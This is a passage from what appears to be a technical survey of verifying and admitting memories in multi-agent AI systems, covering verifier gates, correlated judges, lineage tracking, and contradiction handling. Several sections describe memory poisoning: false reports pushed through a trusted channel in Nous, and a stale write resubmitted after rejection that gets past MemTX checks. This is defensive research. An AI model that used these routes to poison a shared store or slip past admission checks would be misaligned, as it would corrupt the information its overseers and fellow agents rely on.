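| Qwen3-30B | Citations | 90.4% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| | Wider history | 90.1% | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| | Wider history + obligations | 90.7% | 92.9% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations | 83.7% | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| | Wider history | 97.1% | 95.5% | 76.9% |
| | Wider history + obligations | 93.9% | 92.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations | 94.6% | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| | Wider history | 97.4% | 98.2% | 89.7% |
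| | Wider history + obligations | 97.4% | 97.3% | 88.5% |

More history helped all three models keep valid memories whose citations were incomplete. It did not reliably help them reject unsupported memories, and it made Gemma and Llama more likely to accept them. Listing the obligations lowered Gemma's acceptance rate for unsupported memories to 59.0%, the best result in the test, but it still accepted 46 of the 78.

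Without a gate, 20% of the memories in the store would have been unsupported. The best gate would have reduced that only modestly, to about 14%, while losing 6% of the valid memories.

### The distributed-evidence paradox

The "distributed-evidence paradox" in the paper's subtitle helps to explain these results. Valid memories often combine passages from different parts of a conversation. Of the 201 memories that their citations supported, 39 needed several passages together. A verifier that scores each passage separately and keeps the highest score would reject such a memory, because no single passage is enough. The verifier therefore has to check the passages together. But when it is given several plausible facts at once, it tends to accept a connection between them that nothing in the history establishes.

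In the billing case, one log line might record that billing restarted at 02:00, and another that a service in region A restarted at 02:00. Both lines are true, but a model could combine them into "billing runs in region A", even though a different service may have restarted there.

To isolate the effect, the researchers wrote 70 sets of matched examples that varied whether the memory was valid and whether the evidence was in one place or spread out. When the evidence was spread out, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid memories if asked about the memory as a whole, and 11.4% if given the obligations. The researchers then replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length. Qwen accepted 88% of the invalid memories with the plausible passages, under either form of the question. With the irrelevant passages, it accepted 10% when asked about the whole memory and none when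 given the obligations. The main problem was therefore that Qwen treated related facts as evidence of a relation, not that the text was long. Qwen also detected when the support for a valid memory was missing.

Splitting a memory into separate claims can make an unsupported relation between them harder to catch, because the split may discard that relation. If two memories differ only in the relation, a verifier given only the separate claims must score both memories the same. In a further test with 512 examples, checking claims one by one caught 16.5% of unsupported relations on Qwen and none on Gemma or Llama. Asking Qwen about the whole memory caught 60.8%.

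### When extra checks reject valid memories

Giving a verifier more obligations to check can make it reject valid memories. *Memory Is a Derivation* tested this by adding obligations already known to be true, while leaving the memory and its evidence unchanged. With four added obligations, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Its support score dropped for nearly every memory, but most scores had started far enough above the acceptance threshold to stay above it.

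The researchers call this "accumulated verification noise". They took the additions from other supported memories of the same conversation. If the passages shown to the verifier did not also support those additions, a strict verifier had some reason to refuse, so part of the fall would be correct behaviour. Either way, a designer who adds checks to a prompt can't assume that valid memories will still pass.

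### What the two errors do later

Both errors matter because distorted and missing memories each made most answers fail in the same study's comparison, described earlier. The researchers measured distortion with a question whose answer the distortion changes, and absence with a different question that only the missing memory could answer. Each model first had to show that it could use a correct memory and report when one was absent.

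The results therefore show the damage when a task depends on the memory, but not how often tasks depend on it. An operations agent without the region A entry could look up the service's location, but an agent with a wrong entry has less reason to. In a smaller test with ordinary retrieval, invalid memories led Gemma to misinformation in every case and Qwen in 96.2% of cases. Valid memories led to correct answers in 91.9% of cases for Gemma and 85.9% for Qwen.

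### Checking a completed task run

A conversation often contains nothing that could confirm a claim, but a completed task may leave test results or error messages. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses these to decide which lessons an agent should keep from its own work. Its verifier receives the task, a log of the run, the final output and the runtime feedback that the agent could see, such as exit codes, public test results and confirmations on a web page. It never receives the benchmark's hidden answers.

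The verifier scores the run from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- whether the agent completed the task;
- whether the log supports the output;
- whether the commands or other actions were valid;
- whether the lesson would transfer to other tasks.

The last criterion is whether a memory will still hold later, though the score is only a model's prediction. MemGuard converts each score v to (v − 1)/4 and averages the four results into a reward between 0 and 1. If the model provides probabilities for the five possible scores, MemGuard uses the expected score instead of the most likely one.

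In one example, an agent filtered a table, edited the first row and received a confirmation, but never checked that it was the right row. The scores were 3, 3, 3 and 2, which gives a reward of 0.44. To become active, a lesson needs a reward of at least 0.70 and a separate confidence score of at least 0.60. MemGuard can reject a lesson that falls short or hold it in a provisional state, where ordinary retrieval doesn't return it. It can also turn the lesson into a warning, in this case to check the row's identity before editing.

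When the reward is near the middle of the scale or the criteria disagree, the same verifier rereads the log twice more, once with a prompt that focuses on evidence for the output and once with a prompt that focuses on what could have gone wrong. With Qwen-3.5-Flash, all three readings agreed on 69.8% to 79.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Agreement was lowest on web tasks, where the state of a page is often ambiguous. Wang and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that the case is uncertain. They do not count the readings as independent verifiers, because one model reading the same log can make the same mistake each time.

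MemGuard stores the verifier's verdict with each entry it admits. The reward, confidence, label and time of verification later affect how high the entry ranks in a search, which entry takes precedence in a conflict, and when the system archives the entry. Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with a filter that used the verifier once and then discarded its output. MemGuard completed more of the work in all 16 combinations of four benchmarks and four models, by 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points. Unlike the filter, it also merged duplicates, resolved conflicts and archived old entries, so the gap can't be attributed to the stored verdict alone.

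Hiding the runtime feedback from MemGuard's admission step lowered success by only 0.8 to 1.9 points with Qwen-3.5-Plus, and MemGuard still beat ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier memory system in the comparison. The test hid the feedback by setting the status field to "unknown", but the verifier also reads a log that includes tool outputs and errors, which may have contained much of the same information.

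Wang and colleagues also compared the verifier's judgement of task completion with official benchmark results for 51,896 runs. The verifier wrongly passed 9.3% of failed runs. That is far below the 59% to 90% of unsupported memories admitted in *Memory Is a Derivation*, but the tasks differ. A test result often shows whether an agent completed a task, and the benchmark results can't show whether the lesson drawn from the run is right.

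A manual audit of 800 decisions covered all four criteria and found 60 false accepts. MemGuard's later checks kept 38 of them out of active memory. Of the 22 that became active, 12 influenced an action and 6 were linked to a failed task.

### Testing a verifier before trusting it

A team can test a verifier on its own candidate memories before using it to decide which ones to admit. The following steps draw on how these studies chose their thresholds and where their results were fragile.

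1. Collect candidates from the kind of work that the store will serve, and label them against the widest history available. People should check at least a sample of the labels. The sample needs enough bad candidates: with 78 in *Memory Is a Derivation*, a fall of nearly 8 points on Qwen was not statistically significant.
2. Divide the sample by conversation or source. Candidates from one conversation share names and facts, so if some of them help to set the threshold and others test it, the result may look too good.
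3. Choose the threshold on one part. For Qwen, the researchers behind *Memory Is a Derivation* set it on all conversations but one and scored the one left out, then repeated this for each conversation. They limited false alarms, meaning valid memories rejected, to 10% when choosing. If they had simply accepted every memory for which "yes" was likelier than "no", Qwen would have admitted 96% to 99% of the unsupported ones. Gemma and Llama gave scores so close to 0 or 1 that there was no useful threshold to tune.
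4. Score the untouched part once and report two rates. The false admission rate is the fraction of false candidates that the verifier admits, and the true admission rate is the fraction of true candidates that it admits. The false share of admissions is not enough, because it depends on how many false candidates arrive. Zhang and Li's gate admitted 58% of true statements and 30% of false ones in long conversations. When half the candidates are false, that gives a false share of 34%. If only one in ten were false, the same gate would have a false share of about 5%.
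5. Repeat the test when the model or the prompt changes. After a search over nine prompt configurations for each way of asking, the method that scored best on Qwen was not the best on Llama.

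## Telling independent confirmation from repetition

The gates tested in *Memory Is a Derivation* admitted most of the unsupported memories, so a designer may want several agents to report a claim before the store accepts it. Requiring several reports helps only if the agents learned the claim separately. In the billing case, a rule that requires three matching reports would admit region A, although all four entries for it come from one log line.

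### What a copy adds to the odds

Suppose that before anyone reports, the odds that billing runs in region A are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that an agent that looks for itself is four times as likely to report region A when billing does run there as when it doesn't. That factor of 4 is the likelihood ratio of the report. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it once for each independent report, so three of them give

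1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

or odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Now suppose that only one agent looked and the other two copied its entry. They would have written "region A" whether or not it was true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1:

1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1

The odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The three entries can look exactly the same in both cases.

In the billing case, counting the copies as independent changes which region comes out ahead. Suppose the report of region B lowers the odds for region A by the same factor of 4. If all four region A entries were independent, the odds would still be 16 to 1 in favour of region A. With one reading and three copies, the odds are 4 to 1 against it.

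Some agents copy most of the time and check occasionally. Suppose an agent that checks independently reports region A 80% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If a second agent copies the first one's "region A" in eight cases out of ten and checks independently in the other two, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.84, or about 1.14. That is slightly above the ratio of 1 for a pure copy and far below the ratio of 4 for an independent check.

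### The noisy-OR rule in BeliefMem

BeliefMem, a memory system that Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Belief Memory*, stores several possible conclusions about the same thing and gives each a score. After an API has timed out a few times, for example, it can hold both "the API has failed" and "the API is limiting requests". This keeps the alternatives visible to the agent. When a new observation supports a stored conclusion, BeliefMem raises the score with a formula called noisy-OR. For reports of strength s₁ to sₖ, the formula gives

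p = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

Noisy-OR treats each report as an independent chance to establish the claim, and p is the probability that at least one succeeds. Three reports of strength 0.5 give p = 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If two of them are copies of the third, the evidence justifies only p = 0.5.

A language model estimates the strengths, and Liao and colleagues say that the scores are "not calibrated probabilities". A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9, and no score can exceed 0.99. BeliefMem matches new evidence to stored conclusions by keyword, and the merging step as described does not check whether the evidence came from an earlier entry. If each of the four region A entries had a strength of 0.7, noisy-OR would give 0.992, so the score for region A would reach the 0.99 limit even though all four entries came from one log line.

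The fifth agent's report would then cut region A to 0.25, because BeliefMem drops a conclusion to that value whenever an observation supports a competing one. However, a single copy could undo this correction. If another agent repeated region A from memory at a strength of 0.7, region A would rise to 0.775 and region B would fall to 0.25.

In BeliefMem's own tests, the true conclusion ended up with the highest score in 87.7% of cases on a benchmark of long conversations. In a simulated household, BeliefMem corrected planted false memories nearly twice as often as a memory system that stores only one conclusion. But none of the evidence in these tests came from other agents restating what they had read in a shared store.

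### Validators that make the same mistake

Agreement among validators can mislead in the same way. Suppose three validators each make an error on 10% of candidates. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose that in a fraction r of cases a common cause, such as a shared model or the same ambiguous log, makes them act as one, so that they are all right or all wrong. The chance that all three err becomes

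0.1r + (1 − r) × 0.001

| Share of cases with a common cause (r) | All three err |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.56 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

A common cause in only one case out of ten makes a unanimous error about eleven times as likely.

In this simple model, r equals the correlation between any two validators' errors, so researchers can measure it. The row for 0.56 uses a result from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two answers was better and compared the verdicts with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

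Statisticians convert such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models are worth 1.4 votes by this measure. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each. These judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth 3.5 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Adding judges of the same kind helps little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. For this panel, that limit is about 2.6.

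The benefit of choosing models from different companies is less clear. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although it still beat every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues found no advantage from using different companies among the most capable models, where the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

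In the study, strong and weak models shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But independent judges can still be inaccurate. Majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the GPT, Claude and Grok panel did better at 93.3%.

Judges can also share a weakness when the correlation between their votes is low. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on some pairs of answers so that judges biased towards an answer's position erred together. When this affected 20% of the pairs, the correlation among all the votes fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable. None of these three studies tested validators on candidate memories, so a team would have to measure the correlation for its own validators.

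### Another checker or another source

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of independence. Procedural independence means that a different agent does the checking, while evidential independence means that the confirmation rests on a different observation.

A second operations agent that rereads the log with its own prompt is procedurally independent of the first. It may notice that the line concerns a test copy of the service, but it cannot tell from the log whether the line itself is false. To check that, an agent needs another source, such as querying the cloud provider's interface to find where the service is running. A monitoring dashboard that takes its data from the same log would not help.

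A check with evidential independence alone can still miss an error. If the first agent also queries the cloud interface, it can again confuse the test copy with the live service. Having a different agent consult a different source protects against both problems, except for errors the agents share because they run on the same model.

Qi and colleagues warn that a separate auditing agent must inspect the events behind a claim, not only a summary written afterwards. If the auditing agent reads just the first agent's note, it can confirm only that the note contains "region A".

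### Merging supports that share a parent

A system that records where each entry came from can count the observations behind a claim instead of the entries that state it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) calls the central step in this "lineage collapse". The paper represents the evidence for a claim as a graph in which each item has a source, a position for or against the claim and, where known, a parent source. The full procedure for the billing claim is as follows.

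1. Record lineage. When an agent submits a candidate, the system saves its source and any earlier entries it was derived from. The first agent's entry has the log line as its parent, and the other three region A entries have the first agent's entry as theirs.
2. Merge supports that share a parent or derive from one another. All four region A entries form one group.
3. Count the groups that remain. There is one for region A and one for region B, so neither claim has independent confirmation.
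4. Look for counterevidence. The system searches for entries and sources that contradict or narrow the claim. Here it finds the fifth agent's report. It might also find a note that the log covers test services.

A plain vote would have put region A ahead four to one. After the merge, the sensible next step is to ask for another observation.

The designer has to decide what counts as a parent. If the whole log is one parent, two entries based on separate events in it merge into one, and a real confirmation is lost. If every line is its own parent, two lines written by the same faulty script count as two observations. Merging should also apply to individual entries, not whole agents, because an agent that copied the region may well have observed something else itself.

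The weak point is the first step. As *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* points out, a store can log which entries an agent retrieved, but the log doesn't show which of them the agent restated. The system therefore depends on the agents' own declarations, which are incomplete, a weakness that also affected MemTX. A cautious store could treat every retrieved entry as a possible parent, but it would then merge some genuine observations with whatever the agent happened to have read. (How such rules perform in a running team of agents is a matter for later.)

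### Finding copies when nobody recorded them

Where lineage is missing, a system can try to infer it from the data. Database researchers faced this problem with websites that copy from each other without saying so. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed DEPEN, a method that looks for shared mistakes. Independent sources often agree on the true value, since there is usually only one, but they rarely agree on the same false value when many are possible.

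DEPEN uses three quantities: the error rate ε of an independent source, the number n of possible false values, and the probability c that a copier copies any given value. Two independent sources give the same false value with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability rises to

εc + (1 − c)ε²/n

On real data, Dong and colleagues used an error rate of 0.2, 100 possible false values and a copying probability of 0.8. With these settings, each false value that two sources share multiplies the odds that one copied the other by about 400. Each shared true value multiplies those odds by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

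This creates a circular problem, because DEPEN can't identify the copiers without first identifying the false values, or the reverse. It starts with a rough estimate of who copies whom, uses it to choose the likely true values, re-estimates the copying, and repeats until the chosen values stop changing.

DEPEN reduces a suspected copier's vote rather than discarding it, because the copier may have found some values independently. It multiplies the vote by 1 − cP for each source already counted, where P is the probability that the two sources are dependent. If three sources agree, c is 0.8 and P is 0.4 for every pair, the votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or 2.14 in total. The exact calculation, which covers every possible pattern of copying, gives 2.08.

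Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy from a third, and a simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. For Alon Halevy, three sources list the University of Washington and two list Google, the correct answer. DEPEN chooses Google because it counts the two votes for Google as 1.85 and the three for the University of Washington as 1.25. It gets four of the five employers right. Getting the fifth also requires giving more weight to sources that are accurate elsewhere.

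The real data came from 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books. The researchers checked results for 100 of the books against their covers. A majority vote found the right authors for 71% of these, and DEPEN for 83%. Also allowing for each source's accuracy and for similar spellings raised DEPEN's score to 89%. Weighting sources by accuracy without looking for copying got 79%. Being copied often was not a sign of quality, since a majority vote among the ten most copied bookstores got only 58% right.

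*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes DEPEN as the first Bayesian method of this kind to take copying into account. DEPEN's main limitation, according to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), is that looking for shared mistakes does not work when sources copy from a good source. The copies then contain few errors that could reveal the copying.

Agent memory may also provide too little overlap for the method, which needs sources that report on many of the same facts. Dong and colleagues counted likely copiers only among pairs of bookstores with at least ten books in common, while two operations agents may share only one or two claims. A claim may also have few possible values. If billing could run in only three regions, two of them wrong, a shared false region would multiply the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400. DEPEN also assumes that facts do not change, so if two agents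 correctly saw region A before billing moved, it would treat their agreement as a shared mistake.

Language models also make the same mistakes without copying each other, as the judge studies found. DEPEN would probably misclassify such models as copiers, but the lower weight it would give their agreement would still be justified.

### Capping belief by source class

Instead of looking for copies, a store can limit how much any report from a given class of source can change its beliefs. Nous, a memory system described by Singh (2026) in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, keeps a probability for each possible value of an attribute and updates it with Bayes' rule. Every report has a reliability

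r = min(provenance trust, content trust)

Provenance trust depends on the channel and is 0.2, for example, for text scraped from the web. A language model estimates content trust from the wording, so "maybe" lowers it and "confirmed" raises it. Taking the minimum of the two prevents confident wording from raising a report's trust above its provenance trust. MemTX, by contrast, lets a highly trusted source make up for low confidence.

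The limit matters because anyone can write confidently. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, the model rated their content trust at 0.96 on average, compared with 0.25 for hedged statements.

In a simulation, four trusted reports established a belief, and then up to 50 false reports arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The belief stored in Nous never changed. A last-write-wins store changed its answer after one false report, and a majority count changed its answer by the tenth.

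This result depends on the reliability assigned to the false reports. If there are two possible values, a report of reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r). At 0.2 the factor is 1/4, so each false report lowers those odds, and at 0.5 a report has no effect. Above 0.5, each repetition raises them. Suppose the four trusted reports have a reliability of 0.9 and the false ones 0.6. Then 22 false reports outweigh the trusted ones, even if 21 of them are copies of the first. Singh found that the defence failed once the channel's trust exceeded about 0.55. With more than two possible values, the break-even point in the published formula falls below 0.5, to one divided by the number of values.

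Nous therefore limits the effect of repetition only for channels that already have low trust. In the billing case, all the reports come from the company's own agents, which would presumably have high trust, so the three copies of region A would count in full. The system would still need lineage to merge them.

It also needs lineage to trace claims that pass through a trusted tool. False reports that reached Nous through such a tool and took on the tool's trust level succeeded every time. They failed again when the simulation kept the original source's low trust level with each claim, but Singh leaves building such tracking for real tools to future work.

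The cap can also reduce accuracy: when true corrections arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy on a test of contradictory reports fell from 100% to 54%. On 385 questions about ordinary conversations from a standard benchmark, keeping the latest value worked about as well as the Bayesian update, because the conversations rarely contained conflicting reports of different reliability. The results on poisoning and corrections come from synthetic tests in which Singh assigned the trust levels by hand, so they are weak evidence of how well an operator could set them.

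### GovMem and 120 labelled candidates

GovMem, a policy from Qi and colleagues, counts independent support for a claim. It groups similar observations into a candidate and merges those that share a prompt, a tool, a parent event or intermediate context. It then searches for counterevidence, checks whether the claim's scope fits, and either admits the candidate, rejects it or sends it to a human reviewer.

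On synthetic data, GovMem cut "false promotion", the share of admitted memories that are false, from 59.7% under a simple count of repetitions to 4.0%. It still admitted 96% of the valid memories and sent 15% of all candidates to review. Counting distinct sources gave a false promotion rate of 62.5%, because copies can appear under different source names. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic data suit the signals GovMem uses.

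A more realistic test used 120 candidates from 79 recorded agent runs and reports in the team's own project. Human annotators judged 67 of them safe to admit automatically. The other 53 were either wrong or needed a person to look at them. The paper reports most results as rates, which convert into these counts:

| Rule | Admitted | Safe | Unsafe | Sent to review | False share of admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
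| Count of repetitions | 120 | 67 | 53 | 0 | 44.2% |
| Count of distinct sources | 110 | 66 | 44 | 0 | 40.0% |
| Source and scope | 105 | 66 | 39 | 5 | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 65 | 7 | 45 | 9.7% |
| Review all correlated | 61 | 59 | 2 | 59 | 3.3% |
| Dependency-aware (GovMem) | 31 | 30 | 1 | 83 | 3.2% |

The source-and-scope rule counts distinct sources and checks that the claim's scope fits. It admitted 39 of the 53 unsafe candidates, a false admission rate of 74%. GovMem admitted only one, but it also admitted fewer than half of the safe candidates. It sent the other 37 safe candidates and 46 unsafe ones to a reviewer.

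The much simpler "review all correlated" rule sends a person every candidate whose support is not independent and applies the source-and-scope rule to the rest. GovMem made one fewer unsafe admission than this rule, but it needed 24 more reviews and automatically admitted 29 fewer safe candidates. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not beat the simple rule, but suggest it may still suit a team that needs structured audit records or wants to automate more decisions later. GPT-5.5 made five more unsafe admissions than the simple rule but needed 14 fewer reviews, so the choice between those two depends on the cost of a reviewer's time.

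A breakdown of 83 of the candidates helps explain why the simple rule works so well. Of the 46 with independent support, 7 were unsafe, compared with 31 of the 37 with copied, shared, low-trust or unknown support. All four candidates that relied on a shared prompt were unsafe, but half of the eight that relied on a shared tool were safe, so rejecting every claim supported by a shared tool would have discarded safe memories.

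Part of this pattern comes from the annotators' instructions, which allowed them to call a candidate safe only if its support was independent or someone had explicitly verified it. A rule that holds back candidates without independent support will therefore tend to agree with their labels. The test shows that these rules can apply the standard, but it is weaker evidence that the candidates they hold back are false.

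The samples are also small. GovMem's 3.2% false share is one error in 31 admissions, with a 95% interval from 0% to 10%. That error was among the 35 candidates held out for testing. GovMem admitted only nine of those, so its false share there was 11.1%, against 40.0% for source and scope.

### The 133 candidates from other projects

Qi and colleagues then took candidates from public records of two programming agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. In a pilot with 200 labels based on task outcomes, half of the source-and-scope rule's admissions were wrong. The dependency-aware rule made no wrong admissions, but it admitted only half of the valid candidates and sent 75% of all candidates to review.

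A harder set of 361 candidates gave a much worse result. The team picked out 133 for two people to review:

- 11 that had passed an additional verification check;
- 72 that the dependency-aware rule had admitted but that a preliminary check had found suspicious;
- 50 borderline cases.

After settling their disagreements, the reviewers judged none of the 133 candidates safe to admit automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed the verification check, and marked 19 as needing further review.

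The result shows that passing a check can mean very little. It does not show that agents never produce a memory worth keeping, because the team chose the 133 candidates for looking difficult or suspicious. The supposed verification was often standard output from pytest, a tool for running software tests, or a warning message that had nothing to do with the claim. Other candidates were lists of files, accounts of failed edits, or an agent's description of what it had tried on one task. Independent confirmation would not have made most of these useful, because they contained no lesson that another agent could reuse.

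The human reviewers' labels were also an imperfect standard. Before discussing their differences, the reviewers agreed on 78 of the 133 candidates (58.6%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.208, only modestly above chance. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious candidate or keep it for review, and no candidate got a safe label from both reviewers. They agreed on the type of dependence among a candidate's supports in only 56.4% of cases (kappa 0.397). This is a good reason to record an entry's lineage when an agent writes it, since later reviewers may not be able to reconstruct the lineage from the evidence.

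## Finding and settling contradictions

Merging the copies leaves the billing case with one observation for region A and one for region B, so counting observations can't settle it. The system must first check whether the two reports conflict. If they do, it needs rules for choosing between them and a way to correct anything other agents have already based on the rejected entry.

### What counts as a contradiction

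*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) describes a fact by its subject, its predicate (the attribute), its object (the value) and the period for which it holds. Two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and predicate but different objects, and their periods overlap. The two billing reports share the subject "billing service" and the predicate "region", so whether they contradict each other depends on the dates.

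If billing ran in region A until 10 March and has run in region B since then, the periods do not overlap and both facts are true. But the first agent wrote only that billing runs in region A, with no end date. The region B entry therefore overlaps it, and an ordinary change over time counts as a contradiction under the definition.

Two entries can also differ in scope, as when region A serves European customers and region B serves American ones. If a summary omits which customers each region serves, comparing the shortened entries cannot show that both are true. *Operative Contexts*, another paper listed by ICML, uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where outdated or wrongly scoped information guides an agent's actions while staying hidden.

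Some attributes can have several values at once. A company might run billing in both regions so that one can take over if the other fails. In Wang's example, a patient's medication is first penicillin and then amoxicillin. The definition treats these as a contradiction, although a patient can take two drugs at once. A designer therefore has to decide which attributes are single-valued before comparing their values.

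### Fields, similar wording and a model's judgment

Comparing structured fields takes the least computation of any way to detect a conflict. MemTX, TOKI and MemClaw all look for entries with the same subject and attribute but a different value. This gives the same result every time, but it works only if the software that extracts the fields uses the same names for two conflicting reports. If it files one under "billing service, region" and the other under "payments, hosting location", they are never compared.

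Margalit and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tested MemClaw. The service skipped the contradiction check without any warning because they had named the attribute "deployment_region", which was not among those it treats as single-valued. The check ran once they used names such as "region".

Text similarity does not depend on field names. "Billing runs in region A" and "billing runs in region B" differ by one letter, so a search with either sentence will find the other. But a harmless duplicate would score just as high, so a high score can only suggest pairs for a further check. Similarity also misses conflicts between sentences that share few words. If an agent writes "region A closed on Tuesday", the billing entry is probably out of date, but the new sentence doesn't mention billing.

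A language model could in principle recognise all of these cases. However, *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) reports poor results even when every fact is numbered and the agent is told that higher numbers are newer. The memory system HippoRAG-v2 answered 54% of the simple questions correctly, a plain keyword search 48%, and two commercial memory systems, Mem0 and Zep, 18% and 7%. On questions that combine several facts, none of 22 systems scored above 7%. A fixed rule is safer where the store already records which value is newer.

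### Entries that become invalid without a denial

No such rule applies when the new observation never mentions the old fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, in which a later observation invalidates an earlier belief but nothing in the conversation denies or corrects it. Its benchmark has 400 of these conflicts, in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens.

In half of the cases, both observations concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The closure of region A would conflict with the billing entry in this second way.

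The benchmark tests each conflict with a direct question about whether the old belief still holds, a request that assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and a task that depends on the new situation without mentioning it. Each cell in the table gives the score for conflicts within one attribute, then the score for conflicts that spread to another.

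| System | Direct question | False assumption | Dependent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini-3.1-pro did best of the plain models, averaging 55.2%. LightMem did best of the five existing memory systems, which all ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, but averaged only 17.8%.

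Most of LightMem's failures happened after it had found the outdated entry. LightMem compared each new observation with the three closest entries in memory. These included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of those outdated entries needed an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new entries.

When an observation arrives, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, looks for entries about the same attribute and entries in areas the change is likely to affect. A model then decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. Marking the value as unknown suits the closure of region A, because the store has no new location for billing but should stop returning the old one.

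This raised the average from 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone to 68.0%. CUPMem was still worse than Gemini at tasks that depend on the new situation, so marking an entry correctly doesn't ensure that an agent acts on the change. The same team built the benchmark and the prototype, although it chose CUPMem's list of attributes before the evaluation and didn't change it afterward. The conversations are also synthetic and involve a single user, so the scores may not carry over to a team of operations agents.

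### The order in which MemTX settles a conflict

Once a system has found two values for the same attribute, it has to choose. MemTX does this without a language model, by applying fixed rules in this order:

1. Values that are valid at different times coexist. If the region A entry ends on 10 March and the region B entry starts then, the store keeps both.
2. A late write fails. If another agent has committed a rival value since the writer took its snapshot, MemTX aborts the write.
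3. Higher source authority wins. A candidate from a more trusted source supersedes the existing entry, and a candidate from a less trusted one fails.
4. Equal authority goes to review. If two different sources have the same authority, MemTX quarantines the candidate until a user decides.

MemTX checks for late writes before it compares authority, so a trusted source can't overwrite a newer value with an old reading. Suppose the first agent opens a transaction at 9:00, when the store lists region A, and the fifth agent commits region B at 9:05. If the first agent then tries to write region A at 9:10, MemTX aborts the write regardless of the source's authority.

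The rule depends on when the transaction began, not on when the agent made its observation. If the first agent had queried the cloud provider at 9:08, it would have the latest information, but its write would still fail. The agent would have to start again with a new snapshot, so the system has to allow retries.

The authority rule can also keep an outdated value in place. Suppose a highly trusted source records that billing is in region A, and billing then moves to region B. The rule will reject a correct report of region B from a less trusted log unless the entries' dates show that the two values hold at different times.

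### How a rejected write gets in on the second try

Retries also create the gap that the MemTX tests exposed. After the rejection at 9:10, the first agent opens a new transaction at 9:12 and submits the same old reading. The new snapshot already includes region B, so the write no longer counts as late, and region A replaces region B if the first agent's source ranks higher.

The agent may resubmit a rejected claim without malicious intent. In the hardened tests, such resubmissions defeated every method on three of the five models, but MemTX still stopped all the stale values on GPT-5.5.

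Li and colleagues conclude that provenance has to follow a claim until an agent acts on it. Here, the store could keep the original observation time with the claim and compare it on every attempt. The 9:00 reading would still be older than the region B report at 9:12. This would require trustworthy observation times, since the store would accept the old reading again if the agent stamped its retry with the current time.

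### Two time axes and four operators in TOKI

For each fact, TOKI records a valid time, the period when the fact holds in the world, and a system time, the period when the store lists it as current. Suppose billing moved to region B on 10 March, but the fifth agent reported this only on 12 March. The valid time for region B then starts on 10 March, and its system time starts on 12 March.

If the sixth agent restarted billing in region A on 11 March, the two times show that it followed the store correctly but the store was a day out of date. With only one timestamp per entry, this would look the same as an agent ignoring the store.

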